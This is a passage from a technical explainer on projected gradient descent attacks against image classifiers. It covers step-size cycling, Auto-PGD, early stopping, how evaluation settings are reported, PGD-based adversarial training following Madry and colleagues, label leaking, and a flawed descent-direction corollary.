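| 4 | (0.10, 0) | 0.688 |
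| 5 | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.688 |

The first pixel reaches its limit and stays there. The second keeps jumping back and forth across 0.02, and more iterations would not change that. With α = 0.02, the second pixel reaches its best value immediately and the attack succeeds at the fifth iteration. With α = 0.01, the attack also succeeds but takes ten iterations.

### Stopping when an image repeats

In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo and colleagues use these cycles to stop attacks early when they cannot succeed. PGD computes each image from the previous one alone, so if it returns to an earlier image, it will repeat the same sequence forever. If the attack has checked every image so far and none fooled the model, no later one will.

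The argument holds only if the step size is fixed and the model is deterministic. It fails for attacks with momentum because their next step also depends on earlier steps, so the same image can lead to different next images.

Their algorithm adds two checks to PGD:

1. Start at the clean image with an empty record.
2. Take an ordinary PGD step.
3. If the model misclassifies the new image, stop and report success.
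4. If the new perturbation is already in the record, stop and report failure.
5. Otherwise, add the perturbation to the record and go back to line 2, up to a maximum number of iterations.

To save memory, the record stores a hash of each perturbation, which is a short number computed from all its pixels. Two different perturbations could in principle have the same hash, which would stop the attack too soon, but robust accuracy matched that of ordinary PGD to two decimal places on all twelve models tested.

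Those models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, and Doldo and colleagues attacked them with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Cycle detection reduced total iterations by about 90% to 96% on eight models, and by 42% and 46% on two others. The reduction came from images on which PGD never fooled the model, since PGD stopped as soon as it succeeded, with or without cycle detection. On one ImageNet model, for example, the median resistant image took 82 iterations instead of 1,000.

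The saving was under 2% on the remaining two models, both trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For at least half of the resistant images on these models, the attack had not entered a cycle after 1,000 steps. Cycles can also be long or start late. On one CIFAR-10 model, the attack on one image began to alternate between two perturbations after 845 iterations, and the attack on another image entered a loop of four after 934.

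When PGD succeeded, it usually took only a few iterations. The median was two or three on every model, and the mean was below eight.

### How Auto-PGD chooses its steps

An alternative to detecting cycles is to shorten the steps when progress stalls. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size and leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

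1. Set the step size to 2ε, which is enough to take any pixel from one limit to the other.
2. Take a clipped sign step from the current image, xᵗ, to a provisional image, z.
3. From the second iteration on, add momentum by combining 75% of this move with 25% of the previous one: xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)).
4. Remember the image with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. After halving it, continue from the best image found.
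6. When the iterations run out, return the best image.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval lets the attack explore the ball with large steps, and the later, closer checkpoints let it refine the best image. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
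- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects an attack that alternates between two images for the whole interval, because at most half of its steps can raise the loss. It can miss a loop of four images, because three of every four steps, or exactly 75%, may raise the loss. The second condition detects this loop, because repeating the same images never improves on the best loss.

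### Do adaptive steps make a stronger attack?

Croce and Hein argue that a fixed step size wastes most of the iterations in a long attack. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than Auto-PGD reached.

They then compared Auto-PGD on 43 models with six fixed-step attacks, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. Mean robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and α = ε/4, the fixed-step version that most often did best. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models with gradient masking, where the extreme step of 2ε worked better than smaller steps.

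Doldo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models. They allowed each attack 500 iterations per image, which Auto-PGD split among five random starts. Fixed-step PGD was stronger on five models, by 0.2 points on one and by 7.3 to 11.5 points on the other four. Auto-PGD was stronger on the remaining two, by 0.5 and 1.2 points.

The choice of step size does not easily explain the four large gaps. Fixed-step PGD needed only a few iterations for most of the images it fooled, so Auto-PGD would have had to miss hundreds of easy images per model despite its much larger budget. A difference in how the two programs handled the models or images seems a more likely cause, though the comparison does not identify one. The other three gaps are small, close to the average gap that Croce and Hein found.

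Doldo and colleagues also object that the earlier comparison was unfair to fixed steps, because PGD could have moved to a new random start whenever it entered a cycle instead of wasting the rest of the run. Their results suggest this matters little. Restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on any of the seven models, and on two of them accuracy was very slightly higher.

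A simpler way to break cycles is to make the step size random. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, drew a separate step size for each pixel at every iteration, uniformly between 0 and twice the usual value. They tested this on the robust networks released by Mądry and colleagues:

| Dataset | Steps | Accuracy with fixed steps | Accuracy with random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
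| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

Chiang and colleagues found that random step sizes strengthened a short attack on CIFAR-10 but made almost no difference to a long one. On MNIST, an attack with 100 steps of random size was stronger than one with 500 steps of fixed size. Tuning the fixed step size on CIFAR-10 also made ordinary PGD stronger than the original settings did, so tuning alone may have given part of the benefit seen at 20 steps.

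### Keeping the size of the gradient

Sign steps cycle because they don't shrink as the gradient does. Steps along the raw gradient do shrink, but in practice they usually make the ℓ∞ attack weaker. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang et al.) attributes this weakness to the clipping after each step.

For example, if ε = 0.10 and the first raw gradient step raises a pixel by 0.30, clipping cuts the change to 0.10. If the second step lowers the pixel by 0.05, the pixel ends up 0.05 above its original value. The weaker gradient undoes half of the stronger one's effect, because clipping shrank the first step from six times the size of the second to twice its size.

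Yang and colleagues' remedy, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a hidden perturbation h that can go beyond the limits. It clips h only to compute the gradient and to produce the final image:

hᵗ⁺¹ = hᵗ + α∇ₓL(θ, x + clip(hᵗ), y)

In the example, h goes from 0.30 to 0.25 and the pixel stays at 0.10. The only extra requirement is memory to store h. The drawback is that a pixel far past its limit responds slowly if the gradient changes direction permanently. Here, with h starting at 0.30 and falling by 0.05 per step, the image would not change until the fifth step.

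The robust ResNet-18 from their comparison of starting points had these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | After 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at their limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped at every step | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient with hidden perturbation | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

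Yang and colleagues used grid search to tune the step size separately for each attack, which matters because raw gradients with respect to pixels are tiny. For the raw-gradient attacks, they searched step sizes from 1 to 10,000 or more. The sign attack started at a random point and the other two at the clean image, which probably exaggerates the differences after one step.

They attribute the success of sign steps to the number of pixels that reach their limits. The table only partly supports this, since RGD did more damage than the sign attack with fewer pixels at the limit. Their theoretical argument is also incomplete, because it only gives an upper bound on how much the loss can rise at each step, for a network with one hidden layer. This bound grows with the change in the perturbation, but a larger bound does not guarantee a larger rise in loss.

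The improvement was consistent but small, at most 1.15 points. In 19 tests with 7 steps on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, RGD gave lower accuracy than sign-based PGD in 17 and the same accuracy in 2. The version clipped at every step also beat sign-based PGD in 4 of the 19 tests, so using the sign is not always better. The gap between RGD and PGD narrowed as the number of steps grew from 5 to 20, so the hidden perturbation is mainly useful when an attack can take only a few steps.

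### What the convergence proofs cover

For pixel i, a sign step is equivalent to a raw gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|. This size grows without limit near a maximum, whereas the usual convergence proofs require step sizes that shrink.

Two recent attacks bring back the shrinking steps. Tao and colleagues (2025) replace the sign with a scaling based on a running average of past squared momentum, and multiply each step by 1/√t, where t is the iteration number. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, keep the momentum but never let a pixel's scaling factor increase between iterations.

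Both papers prove that if the loss is concave and its gradients are bounded, the attack approaches the maximum. The gap after T iterations is at most a constant divided by √T, so halving this bound takes four times as many iterations.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the images the attack visits, but the attack returns only the last one. The earlier two-pixel example shows why averaging helps when the loss is concave. The attack alternates between the perturbations (0.10, 0) and (0.10, 0.04), and their average, (0.10, 0.02), is the best one permitted. On a loss with several peaks, the average could instead fall in a valley between them.

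Both papers justify assuming concavity by noting that the ball is small and that a successful attack raises the loss. But a loss can rise within a small region without being concave, as the MAX-CUT network's loss does. The theorem in *The Power of Decaying Steps* multiplies steps by 1/√t. The paper's experiments use a constant multiplier instead, although the scaling factors still cannot increase.

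These experiments mainly measure transfer, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one network and tries it on another. Images made with BIM on a ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 37.1% of the time after 2 steps but only 15.5% after 20. *The Power of Decaying Steps* attributes the decline to sign steps overshooting. However, BIM with 10 steps fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.7% of images, so the extra steps may instead have fitted the perturbation more closely to that network.

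Decaying steps improved transfer. Success on the original network was already close to 100%, which left little room for improvement there, so these results are weak evidence about whether decaying steps would lower the measured accuracy of a robust model.

### When PGD looks weaker than FGSM

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that PGD did less damage than FGSM to a small network that detects malicious internet traffic. The inputs were tables of numerical features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They averaged the network's accuracy over ten values of ε from 0 to 0.30, always using 10 steps, and then varied α to find the cause:

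| Attack | Furthest 10 steps can move a feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| FGSM | ε | 71.3% |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | ε | 67.9% |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | ε | 67.4% |

The second column, which assumes a zero start, explains the pattern. With α = 0.01, PGD could not reach the edge of the ball for six of the ten values of ε, while FGSM reached it in one step. PGD overtook FGSM at the first tested step size that let it reach the edge of the largest ball.

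Rajhans and Khawarev give a different explanation, which rests on an arithmetic error. They take 10 steps of 0.01 to add up to 0.30 and conclude that PGD is at full strength at the largest ε and falls short at small ones. The steps add up to 0.10, so PGD falls short at the largest ε and is at full strength at small ones. They also describe the effect as specific to tabular data scaled in this way, but it can occur with any data if Tα is smaller than ε.

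Their recommended fix, setting α to ε/T for each ε, lets a feature reach its limit only if all T steps move it toward that limit.

### Has the attack run for long enough?

A flat loss curve is weak evidence that an attack has finished. The average loss can be flat while the loss on a few images is still rising. The curve is also flat when the attack cycles, as it did in the two-pixel example at a loss of 0.688.

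Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks with step size ε/4 on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. The average loss levelled off before the last step on all the networks, including two trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2.

Durgule argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two robust networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but very different robust accuracies, 8.4% and 68.2%. But the losses come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, about as close as the losses.

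The study also measured the step at which each image is first misclassified, which is more useful for choosing T. The ordinary network usually misclassified images at the first step, while first misclassifications by the network trained at ε = 0.1 were spread over many steps. If images are still being misclassified for the first time near the end of a run, the attack needs more steps.

Evaluators can also repeat the attack with different step counts. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a CIFAR-10 model whose internal state starts at random. They averaged gradients over five random draws and used five restarts. Accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 was 79.80% after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 3.7 points, while going from 50 to 100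 steps lowered the measured accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Even then, perturbations computed on a separate ResNet-50 lowered the same model's accuracy to 70.59%. A flat accuracy curve therefore shows that more steps of the same attack would barely lower accuracy further, but it doesn't show that the attack has found the worst-case perturbation.

### Choosing and reporting the settings

A step size of ε/4 is a reasonable default. It was the most reliable of the fixed step sizes that Croce and Hein tested, at least with momentum. Doldo and colleagues also used it, but noted that it was not the best for every model. With this step size, a pixel may need eight steps to reach its limit from a random start, and more if it changes direction.

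It is also worth trying a smaller and a larger step, such as ε/10 and ε, and counting an image as an error if any run fools the model. If a step as large as 2ε fools the model most often, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking.

Twenty steps may be enough for a quick comparison, but to claim robustness, the evaluator needs to keep increasing the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. The evaluator can use the computation saved by early stopping for more restarts.

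A paper should report accuracy for each step size and number of steps it tried, with the step size α given as a fraction of ε. It should also specify whether the number of steps is per run or the total across all restarts, since "500 steps" can mean one run of 500 or five runs of 100. With early stopping, it should report the maximum number of steps allowed, because the average number used depends on how easy the images were to attack.

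Auto-PGD has no step size to report, but testing several step counts requires a separate run for each, because its checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations. For example, the first 20 steps of a 100-step run are not the same attack as a 20-step run.

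## How did Madry et al. use PGD to train robust networks?

Mądry and colleagues attacked every batch of training images with PGD and then updated the network only on the attacked images. Networks trained this way kept much of their accuracy under multi-step white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The leading robust image classifiers still train on PGD examples, but with far more data, larger networks and a modified loss.

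### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attack problem from the first section, and the minimisation outside is training. Mądry and colleagues trace the long history of such problems in robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

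The two objectives can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.1 on clean images and 3.0 on the worst permitted perturbations, while network B has losses of 0.4 and 0.6. Network A is better under the ordinary training objective but worse under the min-max objective.

If the highest loss in the ball around an image is below log 2 (about 0.69), no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a low loss on PGD examples does not guarantee the same.

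### The training loop

The method alternates between the two problems. Here K is the number of attack steps, η is the learning rate, and "clip" enforces both ε and the pixel range:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch of images x with labels y
    δ ← a random point of the ball, chosen separately for each image
    repeat K times:
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)))
    θ ← θ − η · (average over the batch of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y))
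```

Each training step runs the attack with the weights fixed, then updates the weights while treating the perturbations as fixed, a simplification that Mądry and colleagues justify with Danskin's theorem. The training loop discards the perturbations after each update and computes a new one for each image the next time it comes up, because a perturbation that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights.

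FGSM training is the same loop with K = 1, α = ε and a start at the clean image.

Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST, and 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. They used one random start for each image in a batch. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide.

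### What the attack adds to each update

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the update uses about as much as three. The backward pass in an attack step uses only about as much compute as one forward pass, because it computes the gradient for the image but not for the weights. The whole attack step therefore uses about as much compute as two forward passes.

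By this count, an update with K attack steps costs 2K + 3 forward passes:

| Training method | Attack | Weight update | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, 7 steps | 14 | 3 | 5.7 |
| PGD on MNIST, 40 steps | 80 | 3 | 27.7 |

If a program computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them, each step takes as much compute as three forward passes instead of two, and the CIFAR-10 and MNIST figures rise to 8 and 41.

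### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

With ordinary training, the MNIST network correctly classified 99.2% of clean images but only 6.4% of images perturbed by FGSM. With PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under a single run of the 40-step attack used in training.

CIFAR-10 was harder. Mądry and colleagues trained both sizes of network in three ways and attacked each with ε = 8:

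| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

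PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD-20 from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The best CIFAR-10 networks now score about 30 points higher under a stronger set of attacks.

### FGSM training and label leaking

The wide network trained on FGSM examples seemed almost perfect under FGSM, with 95.1% accuracy, but failed completely under PGD. Even the network with no defence did slightly better against PGD. The FGSM-trained network was also more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, although an attack should make images harder to classify.

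Label leaking, in which a network learns to identify the correct class from the perturbation, can explain the last result. FGSM makes this easy because it moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, in a direction that depends on the label. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it.

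They found the effect on ImageNet. A network trained and tested on FGSM examples scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under attack at ε = 8. They then trained and tested another network with a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class and so never uses the true label. This network scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack. They also re-examined the MNIST classifier from the paper that introduced FGSM and found it leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leaks prevented.

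Label leaking can't be the whole reason FGSM training fails, although Mądry and colleagues blame it. As the first section described, the ImageNet network trained on least-likely-class examples had almost no defence against the iterative version of the same attack, even though those examples had no label to leak.

Tramèr and colleagues offer a more general account, in which training on one-step examples can reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the ball, or its loss surface can curve around each training image so that a one-step attack finds only weak perturbations. On 1,000 test images, they found that a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary ImageNet network, and 7% on the network trained on one-step examples.

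Perturbations borrowed from other networks give another way to test the apparent robustness. Mądry and colleagues attacked their wide CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM perturbations from three sources:

| Source of the FGSM perturbations | Accuracy of FGSM-trained network | Accuracy of PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| A separately trained copy | 92.2% | 67.0% |
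| A network trained on clean images | 53.7% | 85.6% |

Attacks computed from the PGD-trained network's own gradients damaged it the most, as expected when the attacker has full access. The FGSM-trained network was damaged more by attacks computed on another network, a typical sign of gradient masking. Label leaking could produce the same reversal, since the network may be unable to infer labels from unfamiliar perturbation patterns. But Tramèr and colleagues also found the reversal in the ImageNet network trained without true labels, where one-step perturbations caused errors on 26.6% of images when computed on the network itself and 36.3% when computed on an undefended one.

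FGSM training can work better when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close to linear throughout the ball, so FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD. A random start can also make one-step training work at larger ε, though not reliably.

### How much does network size matter?

A robust classifier has to give the same answer everywhere in a ball around each image, so its decision boundary may need to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does.

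Madry et al.'s clearest evidence that PGD training needs larger networks than standard training comes from very small MNIST networks. They began with convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled the size. Small networks trained on PGD examples ended up predicting the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean images accurately. The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

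On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but only 2.1 points under PGD-20. At that scale, the extra capacity mainly reduced the clean accuracy lost to PGD training.

Kurakin and colleagues had also tested the effect of capacity, by scaling the number of filters in their ImageNet network from half to double the usual. They trained these networks on one-step adversarial examples and measured accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy. This fraction rose with network size under one-step attacks and came close to 1 for the largest networks. It mostly rose under iterative attacks too, but never came near 1.

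### Why did iterative training fail on ImageNet?

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, about half a year before Mądry and colleagues succeeded with them. They reported that this was expensive, gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They gave no figures for these runs and no separate settings. If the runs used the paper's general training recipe, they differed from the later work in several ways:

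| | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST and CIFAR-10, 10 classes each |
| Attacked images in each batch | 16 of 32 | All |
| Weight of an attacked image | 0.3 times that of a clean image | No clean images to compare with |
| ε | Random for each image, from 0 to 16 | Fixed for each dataset |
| Start of the attack | Clean image | Random point |
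| Network | Inception v3 | Small convolutional network or ResNet |

The mixing and weighting together left the attacked images with little influence. The 16 clean images had full weight and the 16 attacked ones had a weight of 0.3, so the attacked images made up 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight.

The starting point is an unlikely cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later trained a robust CIFAR-10 network with 10-step attacks that started from the clean image, so BIM examples can work as well as PGD examples with a random start.

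Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to iterative attacks might need much larger models. The MNIST results support the general idea, but later ImageNet results make it less convincing as an explanation here. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes a ResNet-101 trained with only three PGD steps at ε = 4/255, which reaches 46.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD. It has 44.5 million parameters, about twice as many as Inception v3. The largest networks in the earlier capacity experiments were bigger, because doubling every layer's filters roughly quadruples the number of weights. However, those experiments used larger perturbations, with random values of ε that averaged about 5.8/255 and went up to 16/255.

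Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of attacked images per batch, but only with a one-step attack. Going from 16 attacked images to all 32 lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%, while accuracy under attack at ε = 8 barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%. This is weak evidence about iterative training, where the attacked images are harder to learn. They did not report testing the 0.3 weight.

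**Varying ε.** They chose ε at random because networks trained at a single value became robust only at that value. This seems to be a problem with one-step training. Mądry and colleagues kept ε fixed, and their networks were at least as accurate under smaller perturbations as at the training value. We would expect this of a robust network, since the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Neither group tested whether random values of ε interfere with iterative training.

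Tramèr and colleagues suggested that MNIST is unusually easy to defend. Most of its pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding them to 0 or 1 removes small perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues reported that this alone gives similar robustness. The PGD-trained MNIST networks learned a related solution, the threshold filters described earlier. Mądry and colleagues found that these networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer. However, when they built such features by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The properties of MNIST also cannot explain the success on CIFAR-10.

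None of these experiments trained on iterative examples on ImageNet while changing one factor at a time, so the cause of the failure is not established, though several explanations are plausible.

### How is PGD used in training today?

In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call PGD-based adversarial training a de facto standard. Their method trains on clean images first and then switches to PGD examples, which cuts total computation by 8% to 25%. Kurakin and colleagues had also used only clean images for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, although they found that delaying adversarial training longer could reduce robustness to large perturbations.

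Current recipes adjust the number of steps to the size of the task. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses typical settings of 10 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 2 steps on ImageNet. *Generalist++* (2025) reduces the number of steps from 10 to 3 on ImageNet to save computation. PGD training has also spread beyond image classifiers. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), 2 PGD steps per update were enough to make InternVL 3.5, a model that answers questions about images, more robust.

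The leading CIFAR-10 classifiers still depend on PGD training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, which ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes versions of PGD. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 75.28% accurate under attack. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024, so it may miss newer models.

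That model began as a network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, which scored 73.71% by itself. They used 10 PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, as in the original method, but changed much of the rest:

- They trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.
- They used a larger network, WideResNet-94-16.
- They used the TRADES loss, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image, so clean images are part of training again.

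Each update takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes, nine times as much as an ordinary update. The attack accounts for 20 of the 27, computing the clean output for the attack accounts for 1, and the TRADES loss and its gradient account for 6.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added the last 1.6 points without retraining. It froze the weights and replaced internal values close to their average with that average, to block small variations that an attack might exploit. The gradient of this operation is zero wherever it blocks a variation, which could also make the network harder to attack with gradients, so the extra points are less certain than the robustness from PGD training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) also builds on adversarially trained networks, by fine-tuning a new final classifier.

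Researchers can now train ImageNet classifiers on multi-step examples as well. The strongest of the four networks Reznik and colleagues studied, a Swin-L trained with three PGD steps, reached 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, on a sample of 1,000 images.

Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found an average gap of 7.6 points. The most robust model was 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any architecture.

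More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best model. They also found a flaw in the objective, which assumes that the original label remains correct throughout the ball. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model misclassified, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. It makes little sense to penalise a network for its answers on such images. Three people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a perfect score at ε = 8/255 is not a reasonable target.

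On small networks, training methods that need less compute are approaching the robustness of multi-step PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that otherwise collapses in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. Their average robust accuracy under a strong attack was 50.44%, compared with 50.51% for multi-step PGD training.

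Some researchers train robust networks without adversarial examples. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network whose internal units behave like coupled oscillators. The figure is not directly comparable with the RobustBench results, because the network is randomised and needs a different version of AutoAttack. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the strongest results still come from adversarial training and from purification, which cleans up images before classifying them.

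## Does training on PGD examples reduce the worst-case loss?

Training on PGD examples seems to reduce the worst-case loss over many updates, but a single update can raise it. Mądry and colleagues tried to prove that the gradient at a worst-case perturbation always gives a direction that lowers this loss, but their proof contains an error.

### Danskin's theorem

For one image, the quantity that training should reduce is

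φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The weight update uses the gradient of the loss at a single perturbation, the one PGD found with the current weights. Even if that perturbation is the worst one, the update might lower the loss there and raise it elsewhere in the ball.

Mądry and colleagues justified the update with Danskin's theorem, a result from 1966 about functions defined as maxima. It assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights and that its gradient varies continuously with the weights and the perturbation. Call a perturbation a maximiser if no other permitted perturbation has a higher loss. If the weights start to move in a direction h, the worst-case loss changes at the rate

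φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y) over all maximisers δ

The loss at each maximiser changes at its own rate, and the worst-case loss φ changes at the rate of the one that rises fastest or, if they all fall, falls slowest. Other perturbations don't affect φ's rate of change, because a small enough step cannot make their loss as high as the maximisers'.

Cevher (2023) points out in the lecture notes *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that the rate applies only to a move along h. A differentiable function that rises along h must fall along −h, but a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions, as |θ| = max(θ, −θ) does at zero.

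### The error in Corollary A.2

Corollary A.2 in the paper by Mądry and colleagues concerns any maximiser, whose weight gradient we can call g. It states that if g is not zero, −g is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. The proof applies Danskin's theorem with h = g. Since the maximum over all maximisers is at least the value at this one,

φ′(θ; g) ≥ g · g = ‖g‖² > 0

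This correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises along g. The proof then concludes that the loss falls along −g, which does not follow. Setting h = −g in the theorem gives only

φ′(θ; −g) ≥ −‖g‖²

This only limits how fast the loss can fall, but the proof needs to show that it does fall. The loss's rate of change along −g is negative only if g has a positive inner product with the weight gradient at every maximiser. If the maximiser is unique, the only such gradient is g itself, and g · g is positive, so the corollary is true in that case.

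*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample. A gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

### A counterexample with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, and perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B.

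| Direction of the update | Rate of change at A | Rate of change at B | Rate of change of the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient: (−1, −2) | −5 | +3 | +3 |
| Against B's gradient: (−1, 2) | +3 | −5 | +3 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The update raises the worst-case loss whichever perturbation PGD finds, although an update in the direction (−1, 0) would have lowered it. If both losses are linear in the weights, an update with learning rate η raises the worst-case loss by 3η. A smaller learning rate makes the increase smaller but does not prevent it.

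Training can still reduce the worst-case loss. For example, suppose the weights (a, b) start at (0, 0) and the loss is a + 2b at A and a − 2b at B, so the worst-case loss is a + 2|b|. An update against A's gradient makes B the only maximiser, so the next update uses B's gradient and returns b to zero. With learning rate η, the worst-case loss goes from 0 to 3η, −2η, η and −4η. It rises on every other update but falls by 2η over each pair, as much as two updates along (−1, 0) would achieve.

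Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near ties can have the same effect. If B's loss is 0.01 below A's, A is the unique maximiser and the corollary holds, but the worst-case loss falls only if the learning rate is below about 0.0033. A larger learning rate raises B's loss above A's original loss.

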